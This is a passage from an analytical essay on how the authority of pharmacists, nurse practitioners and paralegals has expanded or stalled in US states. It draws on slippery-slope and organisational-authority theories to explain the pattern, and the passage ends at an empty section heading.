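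Several of the early bills came from outside the profession, which Adams considers critical to their success. Supporters could point to a particular need, such as low vaccination rates or rural towns where an overdose might happen far from help. The 2015 and 2016 laws also let pharmacists prescribe an opioid antagonist or an epinephrine injector to anyone in a position to help a patient, not only to the patient.

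Legislators' impatience with separate bills came out at a committee hearing on the tobacco bill in 2017, where they asked what else pharmacists could prescribe. House Bill 191 followed shortly afterwards. Under it, anything the pharmacy board added by rule had to meet at least one of four conditions:

- The patient does not need a new diagnosis.
- The condition is minor and generally clears up without treatment.
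- A simple test can guide the diagnosis. The test must be "CLIA-waived", meaning that federal rules allow it outside a full laboratory, as with a throat swab for strep.
- In an emergency, the patient's health or safety is at risk without an immediate prescription.

The board could not use this power to add controlled drugs, compounded drugs (which a pharmacist mixes to order) or biological products. The conditions were still broad. The first can cover drugs for long-term and serious illnesses as well as minor ones, because a patient whose physician has already diagnosed diabetes, for example, does not need a new diagnosis.

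The board's list took effect in July 2018. The board borrowed heavily from other states and from Canadian programmes that let pharmacists treat minor ailments. It mostly listed drugs by the condition they treat, for instance "drugs approved for cold sores", so that it wouldn't have to change its rules for every new product. It decided against requiring advanced credentials because other states had found that such requirements kept many pharmacists from taking part, and because it thought a hospital residency had little to do with assessing a cold sore.

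The board required pharmacists to use a protocol for assessing patients and to notify the patient's primary care provider. Adams knew of no other health profession in Idaho with either requirement. The board published template protocols that pharmacists could adapt. Under its influenza template, a pharmacist must refer any patient whose blood oxygen is below 90%, so a pharmacy that can't measure oxygen shouldn't prescribe for influenza.

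The four conditions remained after House Bill 182 made the list unnecessary in 2019. Pharmacists still had to meet the standard of care, which means treating a patient as another prudent professional would in a similar setting. If a pharmacist prescribed a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, without checking the necessary laboratory tests, the board could discipline the pharmacist for falling below the standard, even if no rule named those tests.

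Adams attributes this progress to a successful record at each stage. That explanation is plausible for the agreements, which pharmacists had used for more than a decade before 2011, but it explains less about 2019, when the board's list had been in force for at most eighteen months. Adams, who writes from inside the board, also summarises supporters' testimony on bill after bill but describes none from opponents. His paper is a good source on what changed and when, but a weaker one on how hard the opposition fought or whether its objections had merit.

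### Emergency authority during COVID-19

In 2020 the federal government gave pharmacists powers that some states had withheld. It acted under the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness (PREP) Act, which allows the health secretary to protect people from legal liability when they provide certain medical products in an emergency. The Department of Health and Human Services first authorised pharmacists to order and give COVID-19 tests. It then let them vaccinate children aged 3 to 18, even in states whose laws did not allow it, according to *Pharmacists across the country anticipate major changes with HHS guidance expiring* (2024), by NCPA, the association of independent pharmacies.

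The pharmacists' authority continued after the public health emergency ended in May 2023. It was due to expire in December 2024, but that month the department extended it to 31 December 2029. Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS extends COVID vaccine liability protection through 2029* notes that the federal authority overrides stricter state laws. The remaining authority is narrower than a general power to prescribe. It covers COVID-19 and seasonal flu vaccines and COVID-19 tests, and no longer depends on an emergency declaration, according to the American Hospital Association's *Certain PREP Act liability protections for COVID-19 countermeasures extended through 2029*.

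In June 2026 the department announced that it would end the separate emergency declarations that let companies supply COVID-19 products without full approval. Rhoades and Valcarcel (2026), in *HHS Terminates COVID-19 Emergency Use Authorization Declarations*, reported notice periods of 180 days for devices and a year for drugs and biological products. The PREP Act protection stayed in place, as Kyrylenko (2026) reported in *Kennedy Ends Covid EUA Declarations, but PREP Act Shield Remains*.

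It would now be hard to take this authority away. A UConn training course for pharmacists (2025) cites estimates that pharmacies give 64% of adult flu vaccines and almost 90% of COVID-19 vaccines. NCPA reported that by September 2024, all but four states had made progress towards expanding vaccination and testing in pharmacies. The federal health department gave pharmacists five more years of their federal powers by amending its own declaration, whereas New Jersey's nurses needed a vote of the legislature to keep any of their pandemic freedom. APhA, the national pharmacists' association, wants Congress to make the federal powers permanent.

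### From a list to a general standard

While the federal powers continued, more states copied the final stage of Idaho's reforms. Colorado, Iowa and Montana had similar laws by early 2026, according to testimony in the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Supplemental Note on House Bill No. 2676* (2026). California and Kansas then made their own changes.

Under a 2013 law, California pharmacists had to follow a set protocol for each service. In January 2026 a new law, Assembly Bill 1503, replaced many of those protocols with the standard of care. The California State Board of Pharmacy's *Board of Pharmacy Policy Statement* (2025) gives contraception, travel medicines and stop-smoking drugs as examples of what pharmacists may now provide when no diagnosis is needed. The board does not intend to tell them how. Pharmacists may refuse to provide a service if they lack the training or patient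 information, if the service would put the patient at risk, or if the pharmacy has too few staff. The staffing exception could matter when an employer wants to offer more services than the staff can handle.

Detailed rules still govern compounding in California, and the Senate "significantly" narrowed the services covered by the new standard, according to the California Legislature's *AB 1503* (2025).

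In under four years, Kansas went from protocols for three medical conditions to Idaho's four conditions for prescribing. The law its governor signed in April 2026 repeats Idaho's conditions almost word for word, and pharmacists there did not have to wait for a board to build up a list. The Kansas Health Institute's *Week 11 and First Adjournment of the 2026 Session* (2026) explains that negotiators removed the contents of a bill about cosmetologists' licences and inserted the pharmacist proposal along with other pharmacy measures. Legislators had held a hearing on the original pharmacist bill, but the final vote was on the whole package, which passed the Senate 28–11 and the House 84–37. Another act of the same session has since amended the law.

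At that hearing the Kansas Medical Society objected that pharmacists could alter or stop another clinician's prescription, and would judge for themselves whether a patient needed a new diagnosis. The second objection exposes a weakness in the first condition, because deciding that a patient doesn't need a new diagnosis is itself a diagnostic judgement. If a man with long-standing heartburn asks for more of his usual medicine, the pharmacist has to decide whether his symptoms point to something else.

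After the hearing, the committee excluded most controlled drugs and limited emergency prescriptions to what the patient needs until a physician or other primary care provider can take over. It also required pharmacists who start treatment independently to carry liability insurance from 2028, covering at least $500,000 per claim.

Supporters of the general standard argue that detailed rules suit neither the most nor the least able practitioners. In the presentation *Empowering Pharmacy Personnel*, Jennifer Adams (2026), a pharmacy professor at Idaho State University, contrasts the standard with a "bright-line" rule, which sets one fixed limit for everyone. Under Idaho's approach, a pharmacist asks whether the law expressly prohibits an act, whether it fits their education, training and experience, and whether it would meet the accepted standard of care. Two pharmacists with the same licence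 may therefore have different limits, and those limits can expand as they learn.

The Washington State Pharmacy Association compares this with medicine. No statute forbids a family physician from opening a patient's skull in the clinic, because professional standards already rule it out. The association argues that a community pharmacist would likewise know not to prescribe cancer drugs at the pharmacy counter. The comparison is reasonable for extreme cases but less helpful for ordinary ones, where a pharmacist may misjudge the limits of her own competence.

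A general standard also moves much of the checking from before treatment to after it. The board usually learns of a problem through a complaint, whereas with a list it considers each drug before any pharmacist prescribes it. The Kansas board expected that wider authority could bring more complaints and investigations. It warned that it might need lawyers to argue the cases and outside experts to testify about what the standard required, but it did not ask for more staff or money in advance.

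Not every state has gone this far. West Virginia lets pharmacists test and prescribe for certain illnesses, such as influenza, but they must notify the patient's primary care physician within 72 hours, according to NABP's *Telepharmacy Regulation in Transition*. Jennifer Adams notes that pharmacists in New York can make population agreements only with physicians and only in certain settings. Millard (2026) explains in *Standard of Care Regulation* that Oregon's health-system pharmacists plan to seek a standard-of-care law in 2027.

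The United Kingdom also has independent pharmacist prescribers, who take sole responsibility for assessing, diagnosing and treating their patients. *The case of pharmacist prescribing policy in Israel* says this model requires pharmacists to have legally defined levels of knowledge and skill, usually checked through licensing, before they start prescribing. Idaho's board chose not to require an advanced credential and left more of the judgement about competence to the individual pharmacist.

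American regulators now favour going further than Idaho did in 2019. In August 2026 the National Association of Boards of Pharmacy (NABP), whose members include every state's pharmacy regulator, published a model law that states may adopt. NABP's *Model Pharmacist Practice Act* (2026) contains none of Idaho's four conditions. Under the model law, pharmacists could prescribe independently if they had enough information about the patient, kept proper records and met the standard of care, subject to other laws such as those on controlled drugs. Boards could not require express permission for a new clinical service unless the law already prohibited that service. Pharmacists could also delegate any task to anyone they supervised if they judged that the person had the education, training and experience to do it safely.

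## Why has the authority of paralegals widened less?

Paralegals have gained far less independence than nurse practitioners or pharmacists. Most still do only work that a lawyer has delegated and answers for. A paralegal in a divorce practice might draft petitions and collect financial records for twenty years, but the lawyer remains responsible for all of it. If she advises a neighbour about the same divorce forms on her own, she is probably breaking the law. The Washington House of Representatives' *Bill Analysis SJM 8006* (2025) explains that, with a few exceptions, the state prohibits anyone without a lawyer's licence from applying legal judgement to another person's circumstances.

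A few states have added an exception for legal paraprofessionals, who may provide limited legal services directly to clients without a lawyer's licence. Washington created the first licence for these paraprofessionals in the United States in 2012, but its supreme court voted in 2020 to stop issuing it.

### Washington's limited licence

Washington's state bar governors rejected a limited licence for legal technicians in 2006 and again in 2008, according to Solomon and Smith's Stanford University study, *The Surprising Success of Washington State's Limited License Legal Technician Program*. The Washington Supreme Court adopted it anyway. According to the court's *In the Matter of the Adoption of New APR 28*, thousands of people went through the courts without a lawyer every day, many because they couldn't afford one, and some turned to unlicensed "practitioners" who harmed them. The licence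 was therefore partly an attempt to regulate work that people were already doing without permission.

The new practitioners, called limited license legal technicians, could work only in family law. They could explain procedures and deadlines, choose and complete approved forms, and go through the other side's documents with a client. A lawyer still had to review any letters or pleadings they drafted beyond the standard forms. They could not negotiate for clients or represent them in court.

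The court also reassured lawyers on two points that caused trouble later. It said technicians were unlikely to take much of their business, because technicians would not negotiate or appear in court. To lawyers who feared having to pay for regulating their new competitors, it said "This will not happen", because technicians' own fees would cover the cost. Justice Susan Owens dissented because the state bar would have to pay several hundred thousand dollars to set up the programme, which she called a tax on lawyers.

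The first technicians received their licences in 2015. In 2017 the board that oversaw them asked the court to add elder law and health law. The court agreed to widen what technicians could do within family law, but it refused both new fields and asked the board to explore others.

In May 2019 the court voted 5–4 to let technicians negotiate with the other side, attend depositions (sessions where lawyers question witnesses under oath before a trial) and answer a judge's questions in court. This undid part of the 2012 reassurance. Justice Steven González, who had signed the 2012 order, wrote the dissent. In the Washington Supreme Court's *WSR 19-11-041* (2019), he objected that technicians "were never meant to legally advocate on behalf of a client" and that the court was expanding the programme without evidence of success or a business plan.

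Even after these changes, the limits could be hard to explain to a client. Solomon and Smith point out that a technician could help prepare for a trial to establish a parenting plan, but not for a trial to modify one.

### The decision to close the programme

In a business plan in April 2020, the board forecast that technicians' fees would cover the programme's direct costs by 2022 and all its costs by 2029. It also asked for two new fields: administrative law, and eviction and debt. The bar's treasurer, Dan Clark, replied that the programme had already run up a $1.4 million deficit. According to NWSidebar's *Limited License Legal Technician Program Under the Lens* (2020), the bar's own account, he argued that past growth pointed to 128 new technicians by 2029, less than half the number in the plan.

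On 4 June 2020 the court voted to close the programme to new entrants and rejected the proposed new fields. Chief Justice Debra Stephens announced the decision the next day in *Washington Supreme Court Votes to Sunset the Limited License Legal Technicians Program* (Stephens, 2020), citing the overall cost and "the small number of interested individuals". The bar had licensed 45 technicians, 39 of whom were active, and they could continue to practise.

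Justice Barbara Madsen, who had been chief justice in 2012, dissented in a letter. She wrote that the court had "erased in an afternoon" what had taken over a decade to build, without hearing from technicians, lawyers or the public. She called the bar's argument about cost "hollow" because the programme used less than 1% of the bar's budget.

The vote was very probably 7–2, though accounts disagree. Solomon and Smith give it as 5–4. The ABA Journal's *Washington Supreme Court sunsets limited license program for nonlawyers* and LawNext, a legal technology news site, both reported 7–2 and named the dissenters as Madsen and Stephens, who had announced the decision although she opposed it. The court's two letters mention only a majority. However, all four justices who had voted against the expansion in 2019 were still on the court, and Solomon and Smith say that its two newest members also voted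 for closure. Unless one of those four had since come to support the programme, at least six justices voted for closure, which rules out 5–4.

### Was the programme too expensive?

Solomon and Smith put the net cost at about $1.3 million over seven years, or $7 a year for each lawyer in the state. The bar's own staff accounted for 82.5% of the programme's spending. LawNext found that the net direct cost since 2013 was only $231,166. These figures make it hard to believe the programme was a serious burden on the bar. Clark also complained that the programme had broken the 2012 order's requirement to support itself within a reasonable period. The figures don't rule that out, although nobody had ever said how long that period was.

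The number of technicians is also weaker evidence than it looks. Someone who heard about the licence in 2015 and started from scratch would have needed about five years of full-time study and work to qualify. Solomon and Smith count more than 200 students working towards a licence when the court voted, but more than 150 of them were still taking core courses. Many were therefore years from qualifying, and some would surely have dropped out.

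A deeper problem was that the business plan's forecasts assumed the court would approve the two new fields and permanently halve the 3,000 hours of supervised work that candidates needed. At a meeting in May, González said he didn't see why the court should expand the programme "when it doesn't work where it is". The board needed a wider licence to show that the programme could pay for itself, but González wanted to see it succeed first.

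The National Center for State Courts was gathering better evidence in a full evaluation, which stopped when the court closed the programme. A preliminary evaluation in 2017 had been favourable, but very few technicians were practising by then. Solomon and Smith tried to fill the gap by interviewing more than twenty people, including clients, judges, lawyers and technicians. They heard mostly praise and useful detail about how the work was done, but they had no comparison group, so they could not show how the typical client fared.

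The court later gave candidates already in training until July 2023 to finish (Washington State Bar Association, *Decision to Sunset LLLT Program*). That September, *Lame-duck legal tech profession is in demand* (Bullock, 2023) reported that the remaining technicians had more clients than before.

Washington's legislators have since tried to revive the licence. The Washington State Legislature's *Senate Joint Memorial 8006* (2025) asks the court to reopen the programme and extend it to administrative hearings, eviction and debt. The Senate passed it 49–0 in both February 2025 and January 2026, according to BillSponsor's *Washington Senate Joint Memorial 8006* (2025), but LegiList's *SJM 8006* shows it back in a Senate committee by March 2026. A memorial is only a request, so the court could have ignored it even if both chambers had passed it, whereas the legislature's unopposed vote in 2013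 that pharmacists "may prescribe" became law.

### Arizona, Utah and Ontario

Arizona's supreme court voted unanimously to license legal paraprofessionals in August 2020, twelve weeks after Washington's court voted to stop. Arizona gave them much more authority from the start than Washington had. They can represent clients in court, and the original rules covered family, civil, criminal and administrative law. The court added juvenile dependency (cases about children who may need the state's protection) in 2024 and probate in 2025.

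The programme has grown steadily. The Arizona Supreme Court's *Assessing Arizona's Legal Paraprofessionals*, a report on a survey from late 2024, counts ten licences in 2021, 19 in 2022 and 25 in each of the next two years. The total reached 111 by the end of 2025. The report estimates that paraprofessionals had served about 3,000 clients, almost half of whom would otherwise have represented themselves.

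Arizona's paraprofessionals charged an average of $239 an hour, only about 10% less than the $266 charged by the state's lawyers. The court's staff argue that paraprofessionals' cases may take fewer hours, but the survey did not measure clients' total bills. Washington's technicians, who were allowed to do less, offered a bigger discount. Those working in law firms charged around $160 an hour, while lawyers in the Seattle area charged $300 to $375.

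The court has not tested the programme much better than Washington's did. Its task force had recommended a way to measure paraprofessionals' effectiveness, but nobody had set one up by the time of the survey. All 34 clients who responded were satisfied, but the paraprofessionals had sent the invitations. Judges' views are more informative because the court invited 475 of them directly. Of the 180 who replied, only 23% had seen a paraprofessional in court. Most judges who gave an opinion thought hearings went faster with a paraprofessional than with someone representing themselves, but slower than with a lawyer.

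Complaint records are reassuring but limited. Washington's technicians faced two complaints in seven years, and both were dismissed. Arizona's early years also brought very few complaints, all of them dismissed. Solomon and Smith take Washington's record as a sign of competent work, and they may be right, but about fifty people practising for a few years would draw few complaints even if they were somewhat worse than lawyers. Clients may also not notice a mistake in a divorce settlement until long afterwards, if at all.

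Utah chose a narrower licence than Arizona. Its licensed paralegal practitioners can work in certain family matters, eviction and debt collection, according to Utah State Courts' *Licensed Paralegal Practitioner*. Eviction and debt was one of the two fields that Washington's court rejected in 2020. Utah's programme had eleven practitioners in its first year (Wayment, 2021, *Please Welcome the New Utah Licensed Paralegal Practitioners*). The Utah State Bar said in *Licensed Paralegal Practitioner Program* that it would take over the training courses from a university after December 2025. Utah has also strengthened its rules against unlicensed practice. A law signed in March 2026 lets courts act as soon as they discover it, according to the Better Utah Institute.

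Ontario, Canada, has gone further and started earlier, licensing independent paralegals since 2007. Solomon and Smith describe them as able to do almost everything a lawyer can within their permitted areas, including conducting trials. A review five years later found that 74% of clients surveyed were satisfied with the service and 68% thought it good value. Paralegals in Ontario have held wide authority for a long time, so something other than the nature of legal work must be limiting their authority in most of the United States.

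### What held paralegals back?

The most important reason is probably who controls the rules. State supreme courts decide who may practise law, and Washington's court had the state bar, which both regulates and represents lawyers, run the legal technician programme. Physicians' associations lobbied against nurse practitioners, but they did not run the nursing boards. Washington's bar refused to host the technicians' courses online, although this would have brought in at least $15,000 a year. It also had its logo removed from cards explaining the technicians' role to judges, and told the programme's board to delete a reference to lower costs from cards for the public.

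Yet Arizona's supreme court has the same power and used it to expand paralegals' authority. Its administrative office examines candidates and processes their applications, although the state bar monitors discipline. Court control therefore doesn't prevent expansion, but it makes it depend on a handful of judges. Nurses who lost in one legislative session could look for new sponsors in the next, while Washington's technicians had only one court to persuade.

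Solomon and Smith also blame elections. Washington's justices are elected and may need lawyers' campaign contributions, whereas Arizona's and Utah's are appointed. They argue that two new justices, who both faced elections in November 2020, tipped the vote against the programme. But the vote was 7–2, so the programme would still have closed by 5–4 if both had voted to keep it. The court was also elected when it created and expanded the licence. Elections may have made the justices more receptive to lawyers' complaints, but the evidence for that is weak.

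A second explanation is that paralegals lacked a powerful customer. Medicare's 1997 payment change let nurse practitioners earn a living without a physician, and many pharmacists work for chains that can profit from offering more services. Washington's technicians mostly served people with incomes between two and four times the federal poverty level, such as substitute teachers, soldiers and receptionists, who paid the fees themselves. Someone who needs help with one divorce has little reason to campaign for a change in licensing rules.

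Some institutions did want technicians, but they did not have the money or political weight of a national insurer or a hospital chain. One judge told Solomon and Smith that involving a technician could shorten a trial by about a third. Washington's chief administrative law judge, whose office receives about 50,000 hearing requests a year, supported adding administrative law to the licence. In Arizona, a paraprofessional who works on child support for a government agency said the agency had struggled to hire a lawyer for the job.

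The requirements for qualifying also kept numbers down, though they can't be the whole explanation, since nurse practitioners need an advanced degree. A Washington technician typically paid about $15,000 and took three exams. Candidates without enough experience also needed those 3,000 supervised hours, and some lawyers who opposed the programme refused to sign for them. Technicians who qualified were licensed in one stressful field of law and could not argue a case in court.

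Arizona's results suggest that it matters whether paralegals can qualify through experience. The state's exams are hard, with only 45% of attempts at the core paper succeeding, but it lets paralegals qualify through seven years of recent experience in a field, and 68% of its paraprofessionals did so. Most of Washington's early candidates used a similar route, for paralegals with ten years' experience, but that route closed at the end of 2016. Extra fields seem to have mattered less, since family law accounted for 77% of the practice-area approvals Arizona had given its paraprofessionals by December 2024. This casts some doubt on the Washington board's forecast that new fields would bring in many more technicians, although Arizona's family law licence is also more attractive because it includes representing clients in court.

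Finally, there were too few technicians to defend the programme. The survey of North Carolina's nurse practitioners alone had 1,486 respondents, many times the number of technicians Washington ever had. The state bar asked the court to eliminate a seat for technicians on its governing board. The small numbers were partly a result of the other obstacles, but they also made the programme easier to close. The court spared the people with the most to lose by letting existing technicians keep their licences. The students it turned away did not yet have practices or clients.

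## What makes authority widen in small steps?

Idaho let pharmacists prescribe vaccines in 2011, and legislators then kept adding other drugs, though the new law did not require them to. Six causes help explain why one grant of authority often leads to another: shortage and workload, practice that already goes beyond the rules, a safe record under earlier grants, precedent from other places, emergency waivers, and the transfer of the decision to a body more willing to approve expansion.

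### When one step makes the next likelier

In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, law professor Volokh (2003) asks how one decision can make other people more likely to make a second one later. He writes mostly about guns, speech and surveillance, from the viewpoint of someone who likes the first step and dislikes the second. The same mechanisms can also lead to a second step that is an improvement. *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, a law review article on slippery slope arguments, explains that one step "tends to lead" to another if it makes that step more likely, even if that step remains unlikely.

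Sometimes the first step doesn't make the next one more likely. Suppose 30% of voters want no police cameras on street corners, 40% want cameras without face recognition, and 30% want cameras with it. The middle group can vote with the third to install cameras, then with the first to block face recognition. As long as nobody's views or costs change, the law will allow cameras but not face recognition.

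But a first step can lower the cost of the next one. In another of Volokh's examples, 20% of voters oppose all cameras, 20% want only basic ones, and 60% want face recognition and permanent recordings too. In each of the last two groups, 30% think any cameras cost too much. A proposal for the full system would get only 42% of the vote (70% of 60%). Basic cameras would get 56% (70% of 80%), because people who want the full system would vote for them as well. Once the city has paid for the cameras, the objection to cost disappears, and 60% support adding the rest. The voters who wanted only basic cameras then have the system they least wanted, even though nobody has changed their mind about surveillance.

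Something similar probably happens in pharmacies. Once a pharmacy has bought record-keeping software and trained its staff to assess patients for one condition, adding a second costs less.

People also have limited time to oppose small changes. Volokh points out that reporters seldom cover the sixth or seventh step in a series, and that anyone who fights a minor proposal risks looking extreme. Small changes with committed supporters, such as the Arkansas law on diabetic shoes, are therefore more likely to pass.

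### Shortage and workload

A shortage of physicians gives governments a reason to let other people do some of physicians' work. *Reconfiguring health workforce*, a comparative study of European countries, describes national authorities endorsing this in response to staff shortages and rising costs. The clearest American case is the Department of Veterans Affairs' 2016 rule, which let other advanced practice nurses work without physician oversight but excluded nurse anaesthetists because there was no shortage in anaesthesia care. Lobbying by anaesthesiologists may also have played a part in the exclusion.

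A shortage can also shift control to subordinates without any change in the law, because supervisors have less time to check each decision. Aghion and Tirole's model of formal and real authority shows how large this effect can be. If the superior is informed about a decision with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*, then the probability that only the subordinate is informed, and so has real authority, is (1 − *E*)*e*.

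Suppose a nurse practitioner understands nine cases in ten well enough to recommend a treatment, so *e* = 0.9. If the supervising physician has time to look into eight cases in ten, *E* = 0.8 and the nurse practitioner has real authority in 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, or 18%, of cases. If the physician's workload grows until she can look into only one case in ten, *E* = 0.1 and the share rises to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, or 81%. The formal rule is the same in both situations, and the physician can overrule any decision. These numbers are illustrative because supervisors' real values of *E* are unknown.

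The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- Each person learns either everything about the options or nothing, and whether one of them succeeds doesn't affect the other's chances.
- Their interests overlap enough that an uninformed superior does better to approve a recommendation than to reject it or choose for herself. If some options would harm her, and the subordinate can prove that his would not, she can demand that proof before approving.
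- The subordinate's *e* stays at 0.9. In the full model he puts more effort into finding out about the options when his superior intervenes less, so the difference between the two situations would be even larger.

Urgency, like a heavy workload, leads a superior to investigate less before approving a decision, and if she trusts the subordinate enough, she doesn't investigate at all. Aghion and Tirole find that an organisation can gain by giving a superior more subordinates than she can follow closely, because the subordinates show more initiative when they know she has little time to overrule them.

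A superior who has lost real control can later lose formal authority too. If a physician approves nearly everything without reading it, her required signature starts to look like paperwork, and nurse practitioners have made this argument to legislators. The model also predicts that superiors will first give up formal authority over decisions that matter little to them and a lot to the subordinate. Routine refills fit that description better than surgery does.

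Researchers could test the effect of workload by counting how often supervisors overrule their subordinates and checking whether the rate falls as caseloads rise. They would need to correct the count, because subordinates stop proposing things they expect their supervisors to refuse. A shortage is not enough by itself to widen authority, since Washington's court closed its legal technician programme while many people there still had no lawyer.

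### Practice that runs ahead of the rules

Workers often learn and start doing a task before any law permits it. The sociologist Andrew Abbott called this learning "workplace assimilation" in *The System of Professions* (1988). In a passage quoted in *The Shape of General Hospital Nursing*, a thesis on the division of labour in hospitals, he describes subordinates who learn "a craft version" of a profession's knowledge on the job, acquiring much of its skill in diagnosis and treatment without its theoretical training.

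Abbott describes professions competing for control of tasks in three places: the law, public opinion and the workplace. The law has to draw exact boundaries, which often don't match real situations. At work, people divide tasks by negotiation and custom, and the boundaries can disappear altogether, especially in overworked organisations. Staff shortages therefore encourage assimilation too.

*Workplace assimilation and professional jurisdiction* (Johannessen, 2018) describes how nurses in a Norwegian emergency primary care clinic learned by doing work like a physician's, talking with colleagues and consulting medical reference works. They also compared their assessments of patients with what physicians later wrote in the records, which let them find out when they were wrong, at least by the physicians' standard.

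The nurse practitioner's role is the clearest case of practice preceding law. Ford and Silver's graduates had been treating children for years before Idaho passed the first law to recognise such work, so the law partly formalised existing practice.

Yet assimilation doesn't always lead to a change in the law. Abbott thought the senior profession benefits from having subordinates take over routine work, and can do so safely as long as the law and the public already regard them as subordinates. On this view, the workplace boundary can stay blurred for decades while the legal one doesn't change. Many paralegals, for example, have spent years learning family law in a lawyer's office without gaining any right to advise clients themselves. The hospital thesis criticises Abbott for giving too little weight to power, and the paralegals' history supports that criticism, because Washington's bar helped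 to run the programme that might have let them work independently of lawyers.

A different process can make people comfortable with breaking a rule or ignoring a safety limit. The sociologist Diane Vaughan named it the "normalization of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986. On earlier flights, hot gas damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets, although the design did not allow for such damage. Engineers examined it, judged the risk acceptable and kept flying. Each safe return made the damage seem more normal. In Vaughan's account, the engineers' idea of what was acceptable changed along with the evidence, so they did not knowingly break the rules.

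A supervising physician can go through the same process. The first time she signs a chart without opening it, she may feel uneasy. After two hundred charts and no complaints, she may consider this normal supervision. This can happen without the nurse practitioner becoming more skilled, whereas assimilation involves real learning. The Finnish physicians who came to treat prescription renewals as a technical task may have gone through something similar, though they had not necessarily broken any rule. If normalization is at work, people should gradually stop calling the shortcut a shortcut. Normalization is probably not the explanation if they return to the rule after every near miss.

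### A safe record on the last grant

A small grant of authority produces a record that supporters can use to argue for a bigger grant. Adams explains each stage of Idaho's reforms this way.

In Volokh's account of the same process, people come to expect less harm from mistakes. Voters who like an idea in principle may still oppose it because they expect the government to implement it badly. A modest version that works, after some early difficulties, removes that objection.

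But a record covers only what people have already done. One physician quoted by Adams asked how a pharmacist would know when a sore throat was really cancer. Successfully treating hundreds of cold sores doesn't show that a pharmacist could tell. Even a record of treating sore throats may reveal little about rare errors. If pharmacists make a serious error in one of every 1,000 consultations on average, there is about a 37% chance that the first 1,000 will contain none.

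People can also misread a new law's record, which Volokh calls an "erroneous evaluation" slope. They may credit the law with an improvement that had another cause, or notice its benefits more easily than its harms. The people judging the law may also have campaigned for it. Adams describes a tourist who had symptoms of a urinary tract infection in an Idaho resort town without an urgent care centre. A pharmacist treated her, saving her a trip to an out-of-state emergency department. The benefit was obvious that day, but if the pharmacist had missed something more serious, the tourist might have been home before anyone found out, and Idaho's board might never have heard about it.

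Volokh suggests that people who accept the first step but worry about the next should insist on a sound method of evaluation while the first step's supporters still need their votes. Arizona had no such method in place when it licensed its paraprofessionals.

A good safety record seems to help people who already have political support much more than those who don't. If safe records were driving expansion, new authority should come sooner where the record is longer and better. Idaho's last expansion came too soon after the previous one to fit that pattern, and Washington's technicians lost their programme despite having almost no complaints against them.

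### Precedent from other jurisdictions

States can also rely on another state's record or copy its law. Idaho's board chose drugs that pharmacists had prescribed successfully elsewhere. Adams says the board reviewed the research only for safety and effectiveness and treated better access as an added benefit. Kansas copied Idaho's four conditions.

Copying a law can be reasonable even without studying its results. Most people can't investigate every policy, so they take a law's existence as some evidence that it is a good one. Volokh calls this the "is-ought heuristic" and expects it to influence people most on complex questions they don't feel strongly about. Questions about drug lists and chart reviews fit that description well.

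Judges reason this way too. In *Moragne v. States Marine Lines*, the United States Supreme Court had to decide whether families could sue over wrongful deaths at sea, which no federal statute settled. It relied partly on the fact that every state had already passed a law allowing such claims in other settings. Those legislatures had never voted on the question before the court, but their laws had together changed what seemed normal.

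Precedent can also make a proposal look more moderate. Volokh cites an experiment in which half the people comparing two cameras judged the mid-level model a better deal than the cheaper one. When researchers added an expensive model, people preferred the mid-level camera to the cheap one by more than two and a half to one. By the same logic, a state considering a fixed list of drugs for pharmacists may find it more modest now that other states have dropped such lists.

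*Nurse prescribing of medicines in Western European and Anglo-Saxon countries*, a systematic review, reports that the number of countries where nurses may prescribe had grown considerably over two decades. These countries might have copied each other, or they might all have been short of physicians. Kansas is better evidence of copying because the wording matches. States don't always follow each other's example, however. Arizona's court voted to license legal paraprofessionals soon after Washington's voted to stop.

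### Emergency waivers that outlast the emergency

In an emergency, governments may suspend a rule without deciding whether it was a good one. The choice is different when the emergency ends, because employers have reorganised their staff, patients have got used to the new arrangement, and supporters have several years of experience to cite. New Jersey's legislators cited the state's experience when they made part of its pandemic waiver permanent.

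Aghion and Tirole's model includes a version of this problem, in which a superior lets a subordinate start a project without asking and keeps the right to stop it later, though stopping it causes some loss. She will stop it only if letting it continue would cause a greater loss. A project that she would have refused at the start may therefore survive because it is not bad enough to be worth stopping. A legislature deciding whether to restore a supervision rule is in much the same position.

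A waiver also creates a group of people who would lose out if it ended. Volokh uses invented numbers to show how a change in a group's size can change the result of a vote. Suppose half of all voters own guns and oppose a handgun ban by 80% to 20%, while the other half support it by 75% to 25%. The ban loses, with 47.5% in favour. If an earlier law discourages new buyers until only 40% of voters own guns, the ban wins with 53%, although opinion within each group has stayed the same. Nurse practitioners, unlike Washington's legal technicians, had become a large group even before the pandemic. McMichael and Markowitz cite federal figures for 2019 of 200,600 nurse practitioners and 153,980 general practice physicians.

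An emergency can build support for wider authority even without a waiver. Health officials praised pharmacists' help in the 2009 influenza pandemic, and supporters of the bill that became Idaho's 2011 vaccine law later cited that experience in their testimony.

The evidence that temporary waivers lead to permanent authority is easy to exaggerate, because waivers that lapsed get less attention than those that lasted. New York's physician assistants, for example, failed to make their wider pandemic authority permanent. A fair test would follow every waiver and check whether states that issued them later passed permanent laws more often than similar states that did not. Many states were already moving towards full practice authority before 2020, so some of the permanent laws would probably have passed without the waivers.

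### A decision-maker more willing to say yes

Idaho's legislature added six kinds of drugs and other products to pharmacists' independent authority between 2011 and early 2017. After legislators handed the decision to the Board of Pharmacy, the board added more than twenty categories in a single set of rules. The board dealt only with pharmacy, while legislators had to fit each bill in among their other work.

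Volokh's work suggests why legislators give up such decisions. A middle position that requires constant fine judgements can be tiresome to maintain, and people who would have opposed a broad rule at the start may come to prefer it to deciding case by case. He calls this an "administration cost" slope. It fits the Idaho legislators' impatience with separate bills.

But legislators who hand a decision to a keen board may already want the answer they expect it to give, so the transfer may be partly a result of willingness rather than its cause. Idaho's legislature also kept some control, reviewing the board's general framework in 2018 and 2019. Showing that the transfer itself mattered would require a case in which a new body approved something the old one had rejected.

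Washington's state bar governors twice rejected a licence for legal technicians before the state supreme court created it. The court later decided to close the programme. Moving a decision to a small group makes it easier to expand authority while the group's members are sympathetic, but it also makes the expansion easier to reverse if that sympathy fades.

### Learning or erosion?

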